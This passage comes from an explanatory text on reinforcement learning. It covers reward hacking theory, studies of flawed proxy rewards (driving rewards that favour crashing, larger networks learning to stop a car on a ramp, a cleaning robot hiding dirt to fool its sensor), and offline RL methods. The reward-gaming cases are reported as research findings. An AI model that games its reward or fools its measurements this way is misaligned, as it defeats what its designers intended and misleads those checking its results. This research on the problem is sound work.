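The general result follows from the way returns add up. If F(s,a) is the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s, then

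J(π) = Σ r(s,a) F(s,a)

where the sum covers all states and actions. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. There are two exceptions. Rewards with the same direction rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return and so has no direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, these are the only unhackable pairs.

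The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. It also requires the set of policies to contain some policy together with every policy close enough to it. Many restricted sets meet this condition, so the result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

When the set of policies is finite, as with the eight ways of choosing which rooms to clean, a policy cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every reward then forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second non-trivial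 reward either ranks them the same way or reverses their order. The paper also extends the impossibility result to learners that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, and finds that finite policy sets offer no comparable guarantee for such learners.

Neural networks fall somewhere in between. A small network in a very large state space can represent infinitely many policies without including every small change to any of them. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set where a useful unhackable pair of reward functions exists and another where none does, but they give no complete rule for telling which sets have one.

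The definition is also very strict, because it counts a reversal even if the true loss is tiny or no learner would ever encounter the two policies. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, even though the existence of such a policy would make its reward hackable. They propose ignoring small reversals or weighting each one by how likely it is to occur during training. A hackable proxy could therefore mislead a learner, but only experiments can measure how often it does.

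### Rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. In 13 of them, the reward clearly included shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking, or a penalty for changing lanes. Such rules often encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The reviewers studied ten papers closely, including eight of these 13, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the optimal policy.

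For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine rewards, the car that crashed had the higher return. They then calculated the distance per crash at which driving and parking have the same return, as in the example with P, and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still get the same return as a parked car.

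The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of their age group by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The rewards came from research, and one was for a racing video game. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Their figures describe what the written rewards imply, not how often the trained cars crashed.

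Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The reduction then works as shaping and is gone by the end of training.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) settles on eight checks for a reward, including whether it ranks obvious cases correctly, omits something important or counts the same outcome twice. It found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. According to the review, driving is so complex that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand, such as working out whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour.

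### Tuning by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward weights and trained again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed did the same.

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of reward design in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They compared 5,196 such rewards, changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. How the rewards ranked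 under one setting was largely uncorrelated with how they ranked under another. A reward tuned for one algorithm may therefore perform badly with another, even on the same task.

They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed from the one they intended.

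Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to the experts rating how good each situation was compared with the others, although the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, because food is then within reach, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The order is sensible. But if the agent eats for ten steps, walks six steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, and walks six steps back, it earns 10 − 6 + 4.8 = 8.8 in 22 steps, or 0.4 per step. If it stays at the water and drinks, it is thirsty in about one step out of ten and earns about 0.62 per step, so the best policy under this reward never eats.

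The grid has only four quantities to reward, and a designer working on a robot with dozens of sensors has many more ways to make this mistake. But the experts were doing a short exercise, and a team that spends months on a reward might catch more errors.

### More capable agents

A flawed reward can seem harmless until a better learner optimises it. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: insulin dosing, traffic control, the response to a COVID outbreak, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a proxy and then measured its true reward. Their main experiment varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

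| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
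| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows them all to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the car on the ramp stops and never arrives, while the others continue at 30, the average is 28.6.

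Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen proxy and true reward agree, and might have expected the same of larger ones. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have helped much either, because Pan and colleagues found that it was positive in most cases, often strongly, even where hacking occurred.

They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Each of three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

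The researchers built these proxies to be flawed, so five failures out of nine doesn't show how often ordinary rewards fail. More capability didn't always hurt. In Riverraid with a penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But the table's results depend partly on which aspect of capability is varied. When the Riverraid reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training did eventually lower the true reward.

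### Constraints in place of penalty weights

With a constrained Markov decision process, a designer can limit crashes to one per million kilometres directly instead of looking for a penalty that would produce that rate. The limit also keeps its meaning if someone later changes the reward for speed. The designer still has to know which harms to limit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that constraints merely shift the difficulty from the reward to the choice of constraints and weights.

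Osei's cleaning robot shows both sides. Osei defined a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt the robot covers and 1 for any dirt it is still carrying at the end. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still on board, so

gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + cost

If a hard limit caps the cost at K, the robot must have delivered at least the gain in sensor score minus K. This guarantee is exact, but it holds only because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor and gave each one a cost.

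The experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of a hard limit. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, and its sensor score was still 23. The evidence is thin because it comes from one room layout and one final run per robot, and the improved robot also had 60% more training episodes and demonstrations of honest cleaning. The report's figures for the original robot also conflict, since a sensor score of 23 implies that three pieces had disappeared from view, while the check of the formula uses two.

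### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't list every exploit can instead keep the learner close to behaviour people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues base this approach on how designers choose proxies. Average speed seems a good measure of traffic flow because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy.

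Unlike the definition of hackability, this one allows arbitrarily large errors in places the base policy rarely visits. It also specifies how bad the result must be to count as hacking.

A limit on the damage follows from the correlation. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can profit from the remainder only by changing how often it visits states and takes actions, so

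true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

where both gains are relative to the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the two policies' visits differ:

χ² = Σ w₀(s,a) [w(s,a)/w₀(s,a) − 1]²

Here w₀ and w are the discounted shares of time that the base policy and the new policy spend on each state-action pair. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

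Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a χ² penalty on differences in visits during training. Penalising differences in the action probabilities at each state is more common, but it can miss large changes in outcome, because a slight but constant difference in steering is enough to take a car off the road. The penalty on visits raised the true reward above the base policy's in all four tests, which covered traffic, COVID, insulin dosing and a language model. Penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some of these tests.

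The penalty discourages new behavior whether it is good or bad. If a better strategy requires a state that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for that strategy. The appropriate penalty strength also depends on r, which the designer can't calculate without some knowledge of the true reward. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the difference in visits, so the bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

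### Learned rewards

Designers can avoid setting weights by learning the reward from people. In response to the boat race, OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to rate the boat's behaviour, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It noted that the last idea could fail, for example, if most racing games penalise driving off the road only slightly, because a learner might then apply the same small penalty where leaving the road is dangerous.

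A learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a poor policy. Suppose it gives one point too many in one situation out of a thousand and is correct in the rest. Its average error on the data is 0.001, but a policy that reaches that situation at every step collects the extra point each time. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) calls this an error-regret mismatch and attributes it mainly to the shift in behaviour during optimisation. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing that policy before deployment. Language models trained on learned rewards have provided many examples of the problem.

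### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward as program code. Two early systems were Eureka, which tries many candidate rewards in parallel simulations and keeps improving the best, and Text2Reward, which turns a description of the task into code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and a program checks for warning signs, such as a high shaped reward combined with a success rate below 20%. The model then revises the code, up to three times.

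The tests mainly used small grid worlds, with ten random seeds per condition. In a task where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% with the revised reward. In a harder task with a corridor, the success rate was 31.2% with a single draft of the reward and 86.7% after revision, though results varied widely between seeds. When drafts failed, it was usually because the agent could collect shaping rewards without finishing the task, or because the model had used the program's interface incorrectly.

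The diagnosis may account for little of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues just listed the common mistakes in the prompt, they recovered much of the gain. When they gave both methods the same advice and compared them on two tasks with three language models, none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one grid with lava, agents without shaping succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.4% for agents with the revised reward.

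Revising a reward also requires a reliable measure of success, which designers of difficult tasks lack. In simulated running tasks, which have no clear point of success, the original warning signs gave false alarms and made the rewards worse.

These rewards aren't potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) avoids this by using a language model's score of the agent's progress as the potential. They argue that wrong scores can then slow learning but can't change the optimal policies. This holds while the agent pursues one subgoal, but when the subgoal changes, their formula uses the old subgoal's score on arrival and the new subgoal's score on the next step. Suppose the agent finishes "get the key" with a score of 1, the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.2, and γ is 0.9. The formula adds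 0.9 × 1 on arrival but subtracts only 0.2 on the next step, which is 0.9 × 0.2 after discounting, so the two terms don't cancel. If an agent can make the planner switch subgoals repeatedly, it may gain reward from every switch. Using the new subgoal's score on arrival would add 0.9 × 0.2 instead, and the terms would cancel.

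## Why learning from another policy's data goes wrong

A learner with a correct reward can still fail if another policy collected its data. Hospitals and factories often have years of records from doctors, operators or older controllers, and Q-learning can in principle learn from any of them. But its value estimates sometimes diverge, growing without limit. At other times the estimates stay finite but are far too high for actions that are rare or absent in the data. This extrapolation error is harder to notice because the inflated estimates may look plausible.

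### The deadly triad

A learner's estimates can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook. Function approximation means that states share adjustable weights, as in a neural network, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* point out that the triad can be unstable even if the approximation is linear and the learner only has to evaluate a fixed policy.

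An example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy uses only two states and one weight, w. The learner estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. Both true values are therefore zero, and both estimates would be exactly right if w were 0.

The learner updates w by temporal-difference learning, which works like Q-learning but estimates the values of states under a fixed policy:

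w ← w + α [ r + γv(s′) − v(s) ] × g(s)

Here g(s) is how fast v(s) changes with w, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Let γ be 0.99 and α be 0.1. In the first state, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the estimate is w, so the error is 0.98w and the new weight is

w + 0.1 × 0.98w = 1.098w

The update moves the estimate towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight and moves away almost twice as fast. Hanna uses these settings in lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin, starting from w = 10. After 100 updates on the first state, w would be about 115,000.

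Updates on the second state pull w back, but only slightly. The target there is 1.98w and the estimate is 2w, so the error is −0.02w and each update multiplies w by 0.996. If a share p of the updates falls on the first state, the average change per update is

0.1 × [0.98p − 0.04(1 − p)] w = 0.1 × (1.02p − 0.04) w

This is positive when p is above 0.04/1.02, or about 3.9%. If the updates are split equally between the states, w grows by 4.7% per update on average.

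### Removing one part of the triad

Without function approximation, each state has its own entry in a table. Suppose the entries start at 10 and 20. Updates on the first state raise its entry to at most 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. Updates on the second state gradually lower its entry to zero, so the first entry also falls to zero. But a table doesn't generalise, so the learner has to visit every state to learn its value. This is impossible for a robot with a camera, which never sees the same image twice.

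Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which is zero, so each update on the first state multiplies w by 0.9. However, the learner can't learn from a run until it ends, and whole returns vary more than single rewards. If another policy chose the actions, the learner also has to multiply importance ratios over many steps, which can make its estimates extremely variable.

A compromise is to add up several actual rewards before bootstrapping. With ten rewards, w diverges only if more than 32% of updates are to the first state. With 69 or more, no mix of updates makes it diverge, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just below one half, which makes the first state's target smaller than its estimate.

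An on-policy learner updates each state as often as its own policy visits it. A run visits the first state once and then stays in the second, where 24 updates are enough to cancel one update on the first. Murphy explains that on-policy learning improves the value function and the policy together, so they become consistent. However, an on-policy learner cannot use old logs or learn about a new policy while a safer one controls the machine.

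### Baird's counterexample and the on-policy guarantee

Leemon Baird published an earlier example of divergence in 1995. The usual textbook version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The target policy always moves to the seventh state, while the behaviour policy usually moves to one of the other six. All seven value estimates share one weight, which counts double in the seventh. When the seventh estimate is the highest, updates on the other six states raise the shared weight, and the rare updates on the seventh barely lower it. The weights grow without limit, even though they could represent any set of values for the seven states.

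Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that temporal-difference learning with linear function approximation converges if states appear in the data in the same proportions as the target policy visits them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof. When the proportions match, the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Errors in the next state's value are then no larger on average than errors in the current state's value, and discounting shrinks them. In the two-state example, the proportions don't match if all updates fall on the first state, and the estimate is then wrong by w while its target is wrong by 1.98w.

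Hanna suggests that off-policy learning may be fine if the behaviour and target policies are close, since they then visit similar states. In the two-state example, they would have to be very close when γ is 0.99. The on-policy guarantee also covers only linear approximation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator with which even on-policy learning diverges.

### Attempts to repair the triad

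Many deep learning systems use a target network, a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the targets and is periodically replaced by a fresh copy. In the two-state example, suppose the learner fits w as well as it can to the frozen targets before each replacement. If the data contain both states equally, each replacement multiplies w by about 1.19. The threshold for divergence is still 3.9%. Kang concludes more generally that a target network changes the path of the estimates but not where they end up.

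*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several divergent methods with linear approximation converge when combined with a modified target network and ridge regularisation, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty does not bias the estimates in the two-state example, where the right answer is zero, but it does in other problems.

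*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning as the two most important solutions when evaluating a fixed policy. Gradient methods use a second set of weights to follow the slope of a fixed error measure. Emphatic methods give more weight to states whose values other estimates depend on. If both states appear equally often in the two-state data, emphatic weighting reduces the first state's share to 0.5%, well below the threshold.

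### How often deep networks diverge

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s even though it combines all three parts of the triad. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018). They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

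None of the runs diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning produced estimates above 100, which van Hasselt and colleagues call soft divergence. Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to plausible levels. Similarly, if the learner in the two-state example can also adjust a second parameter u, so that the values are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values grow at first and then fall to zero.

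The table shows how often soft divergence occurred as each part of the triad became stronger or weaker. Double Q-learning uses separate networks to choose the best next action and to estimate its value. Prioritised replay repeats the steps with the largest errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy visits.

| Change | Ordinary Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
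| Ten actual rewards before bootstrapping instead of one | 94% → 21% | Also fell |
| Strong prioritisation instead of none | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% → 67% | About 10% throughout |

The theory predicts the first two results. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a more flexible network can treat states more independently, as a table does. With ordinary Q-learning, larger networks were less stable, though they also achieved the best scores.

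Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse, but some did well even with value estimates around 1,000. An agent that overestimates every action in a state by a similar amount still ranks them correctly. The best combination of settings used ordinary Q-learning with ten-step returns.

These results are only partly reassuring for learning from logs. Each DQN learned from its own last million steps, so its data were never far from its current policy. Kang cites 2021 experiments by Ruosong Wang and colleagues in which neural networks diverged on off-policy data even after some pre-training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case among the method's practical weaknesses.

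### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning can overestimate values even when its estimates don't diverge, because its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. With 100 actions, it averages about 2.5.

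Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states. Suppose every state has ten such actions and the errors persist during training. If estimates are already too high by b on average, the next target is too high by γ(b + 1.54). With γ = 0.9, the bias settles where

b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54), so b ≈ 13.9

A learner would then estimate a return of about 14 in an environment with no reward. The estimates are finite and stable, so watching for rapid growth would not reveal the problem.

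Double Q-learning removes this bias if the errors in its two sets of value estimates are independent. The action that looks best in one set then has an average error of zero in the other. But networks trained on the same fixed data tend to make similar mistakes, so the second network may repeat the first one's error.

Overestimation does more damage when some actions have much less data than others, because their estimates have larger errors. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and appears in the log so often that its estimate is almost exact. Nine other actions are worth 0 and appear once each, with an error variance of 1. The chance that at least one of these nine estimates exceeds 1 is 79%, and when that happens the learner chooses a worthless action over the best one.

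### Actions the data never tried

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the data. Suppose a log contains a coffee robot's deliveries at speeds from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, and the average return rises from 2 at the lowest speed to 6 at the highest. A learner that fits a straight line to these data predicts a return of 20 at 2 metres per second, but at that speed the coffee spills and the return is 0.

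If the robot can choose any speed up to 2 metres per second, maximisation selects the speed furthest from the data. With γ = 0.9, the target for the preceding state becomes 0.9 × 20 = 18, whereas the best logged speed would give 5.4. This spreads the error to states that the log covers well.

The same thing can happen without function approximation. Suppose the learner has a table whose entries all start at 10, and the log contains only trips around the rug. The entry for going around falls to its true value of 6.56. The entry for crossing stays at 10, so the learner always chooses to cross the rug, which is actually worth 5.67.

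Fujimoto and colleagues identify two further causes. If outcomes are random, a small sample can misrepresent them. A log with three rug crossings has a 34% chance of containing no spill, and crossing the rug would then look worth 8.1. A neural network also fits situations that are common in the log more closely than rare ones, so it may be inaccurate in the situations the new policy encounters most, even if the log contains some data about them.

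### The Hopper experiments

To measure the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues trained learners on recorded data from Hopper, a simulated robot that hops on one leg. They used DDPG, which has a critic and an actor network like its successor D4PG. The learners could not act in the simulator themselves. They received one of three datasets:

- everything that another DDPG agent did during a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions for variety;
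- the same growing data that another DDPG agent was collecting and learning from at the time, with less noise;
- a million steps from a fully trained agent.

With every dataset, the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second dataset provides the most striking comparison, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same time, yet there was still a large gap in every trial. Only one of the agents had chosen the actions, and only that agent had stable value estimates.

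The learner also failed to learn the task from the expert data. It soon began choosing actions the expert had never taken, and its estimates grew rapidly.

These experiments do not completely isolate extrapolation error, because DDPG combines all three parts of the deadly triad. Its value estimates were unstable or divergent with all three datasets. But a version that mostly chose actions similar to the logged ones had stable estimates and matched or beat the data-collecting agent each time, which suggests that unfamiliar actions were a major cause of the instability. The experiments used small simulated tasks, though Fujimoto and colleagues expect real tasks to be harder to cover with data.

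### Why a fixed dataset cannot correct the error

An online learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them. If it expects a return of 20 from driving at 2 metres per second, it drives at that speed, spills the coffee and lowers the estimate. Overestimation then encourages exploration, as optimism does in upper confidence bound methods. But the coffee has to be spilled for the estimate to be corrected, and on a dangerous machine the equivalent trial may be the one that has to be prevented.

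A learner with a fixed dataset cannot run this test. The dataset has no delivery at 2 metres per second that would contradict the estimate of 20, and further training only fits the other estimates more closely to targets that contain the error.

This also explains how two agents trained on identical data can end up so different. They start with different random networks and overestimate different actions. The agent that acts tries the actions it overestimates, and the results enter the shared data. This data corrects the other agent's mistakes only if the first agent happens to try the same actions in similar states.

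### Coverage

Whether the data can correct a policy's value estimates depends on their coverage, the extent to which they contain the states and actions that the policy would visit. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, a policy's value can be calculated without error for every possible reward if and only if the data contain every state-action pair that the policy visits. One example of each pair is enough in this setting, but when outcomes are random, an exact value may require infinitely many.

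With partial coverage, the possible error depends on how unevenly the data represent the policy. Let d(s,a) be the share of time that the target policy spends on a state-action pair, let m(s,a) be that pair's share of the data, and let C be the largest value of d/m. Then

average squared error under the policy ≤ C × average squared error on the data

Suppose the policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, and no other pair has a larger ratio. Then C is 100, so an average squared error of 0.01 on the data can coexist with an average squared error of 1 under the policy. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, C is infinite, and accuracy on the data doesn't guarantee any accuracy under the policy.

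More data therefore helps only if it improves coverage or makes estimates more accurate where the policy goes. If the coffee robot's log grows from 10,000 to a million deliveries at the same speeds, random errors in the average returns at those speeds shrink by a factor of ten. But the straight line still predicts a return of about 20 at 2 metres per second, where a hundred deliveries would be far more useful than the extra 990,000 at the original speeds.

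The data do not have to contain complete runs of the target policy. If one run goes from the door to the kitchen and another goes from the kitchen to the table, bootstrapping can combine them into a route that no recorded run followed. This is a major advantage of learning from value estimates over imitation.

Learning can diverge even when the data have good coverage. The data in the two-state example contain every possible transition, but w still grows if the first state appears too often.

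Coverage can also get worse during training. A policy that starts close to the logged behaviour may be well covered at first, but as the learner maximises its value estimates, the policy moves towards actions with inflated estimates, which tend to be the ones with the least data. Offline learning methods therefore lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the data. Varied data may not be enough on its own, as the first Hopper dataset showed.

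## Methods for learning from fixed data

Offline learning methods limit the damage from inflated value estimates in four main ways. The learner can stay close to the logged behaviour, lower its estimates for actions missing from the log, use only logged actions in its updates, or train in a learned model while avoiding places where the model is uncertain.

Suppose a coffee robot stands in a doorway and can drive to the table at 0.2, 0.4 or 1.0 metres per second. Its log contains eight drives at 0.2, which each returned 4, and two at 0.4, which each returned 6. It has no drives at 1.0, which would spill the coffee and return 0, but the robot's neural network estimates a return of 10 for that speed. If γ is 0.9 and the step into the doorway has a reward of 0, Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate, gives that step a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Using the best logged speed instead would give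 a target of 5.4. A robot that copies the logged mix of speeds would average 4.4 per drive, so a useful method has to do better than 4.4 without choosing 1.0.

### Staying close to the logged behaviour

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps unfamiliar actions out of the targets. It uses the ordinary update, but the maximum covers only actions that the log contains for the next state:

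target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over a′ with (s′,a′) in the log

In the doorway the maximum is 6, the target is 5.4, and the robot drives at 0.4. If outcomes are not random and the log consists of complete runs, the method converges to a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from every logged state. This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because one lucky drive at 0.4 would look as good as a reliable one.

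A robot with continuous controls almost never repeats an action exactly, so the deep version, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose n actions like those in the log. It then adjusts each action by at most Φ and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the logged actions, and with large values of both it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this demonstrator, but imitation and ordinary deep reinforcement learning did poorly. When the data came from an undisturbed expert, imitation did best. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), however, reported that existing methods for fixed data failed to outperform a single behaviour policy when trained on its data.

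A simpler method subtracts an imitation penalty when it trains the policy:

maximise Q(s,π(s)) − α × average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the logged actions a

For the speeds 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 in the doorway, the average squared distances from the logged speeds are 0.008, 0.032 and 0.584. With α = 20, the scores are 3.84, 5.36 and −1.68, so the robot chooses 0.4. If α is below about 7.2, it drives at 1.0 and spills the coffee. If α is above about 83, it drives at 0.2, because the penalty favours speeds that are common in the log, even over better ones.

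### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the value estimates themselves. In its usual form, it minimises

α [ log Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) over logged actions ] + ½ × average squared error

where the sum covers all actions and the squared error is the distance from the usual targets. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it pushes down whichever action looks best. The next term pushes logged actions back up.

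In the doorway, the estimate for driving at 1.0 starts highest, but no logged drives support it, so it falls far below the others. With α = 0.1, the estimates for 0.4 and 0.2 settle at 5.68 and 4.08, and the robot correctly drives at 0.4. With α = 2, they settle at 4.06 and 4.49, and the robot drives at 0.2 instead. The ranking of these two estimates reverses when α is about 1.07.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that conservative Q-learning underestimates the value of the policy it is training, provided the policy changes slowly and some mild conditions hold. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high, like the 4.08 for a speed that returns 4.

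The underestimate depends on how far the policy departs from the log. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), without approximation error it follows

χ² = Σ (π(a|s) − μ(a|s))² / μ(a|s)

where μ is the behaviour policy. Always driving at 0.4 gives a χ² of 4, and always driving at 0.2 gives 0.25. The better policy therefore receives sixteen times the penalty because the log contains fewer examples of it. The same paper mixed expert data with random actions on two simulated robots, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

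### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks the network about an action outside the log. It estimates how good a state is with an expectile, a kind of average that gives high values more weight. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines it, V(s) minimises the average over logged actions of

w × (Q(s,a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise

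The setting τ lies between 0 and 1. When τ is 0.5, V is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action, as *HOFLON* (2025) explains in a study of industrial process control. In the doorway, V is 4.40 at τ = 0.5, 5.38 at τ = 0.9 and 5.92 at τ = 0.99.

IQL then trains Q towards r + γV(s′). With τ = 0.9, the target for the step into the doorway is 0.9 × 5.38 = 4.85. The estimate of 10 for the missing speed does not affect this target. Q is trained with an ordinary squared error, so it averages over random outcomes, and the expectile favours good actions over lucky results. However, if the log contains few examples of an action, its Q estimate may depend on luck, and a high τ gives that estimate more influence.

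The learner still has to turn these values into a policy. The original method copies logged actions, weighting each by exp(α(Q − V)). The resulting policy drives at 0.4 in 65% of cases with α = 1 and 99% with α = 3, compared with 20% without the weights.

### Penalising uncertainty in a learned model

Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced MOPO in 2020. It uses the log to train a model of how actions change the state, then lets the policy practise in that model. The policy may exploit the model's errors by going wherever it wrongly predicts a high reward. MOPO therefore trains on a reduced reward:

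r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u estimates the model's error from the spread that several neural networks predict for the next state. If u is at least as large as the true error and the penalty weight λ is large enough, the policy's return in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real return.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 10 at 1.0 metres per second, with u = 8, and a return of 6 at 0.4 metres per second, with u = 0.5. With λ = 1, subtracting λu gives penalised returns of 2 and 5.5, so the robot chooses the slower speed and avoids the spill. If it could also drive at 0.5 metres per second, with a predicted return of 7 and u = 0.8, the penalised return would be 6.2 and it would choose that speed, although the log contains no example of it. Methods that restrict the learner to logged actions do not allow this choice. However, the penalty is too small if all the networks make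 the same mistake.

SOOPER, the safe exploration method described earlier, adds uncertainty to the reward because it can collect data that reduce the uncertainty. An offline learner can't collect new data, so MOPO subtracts the uncertainty from the reward.

### When copying is enough

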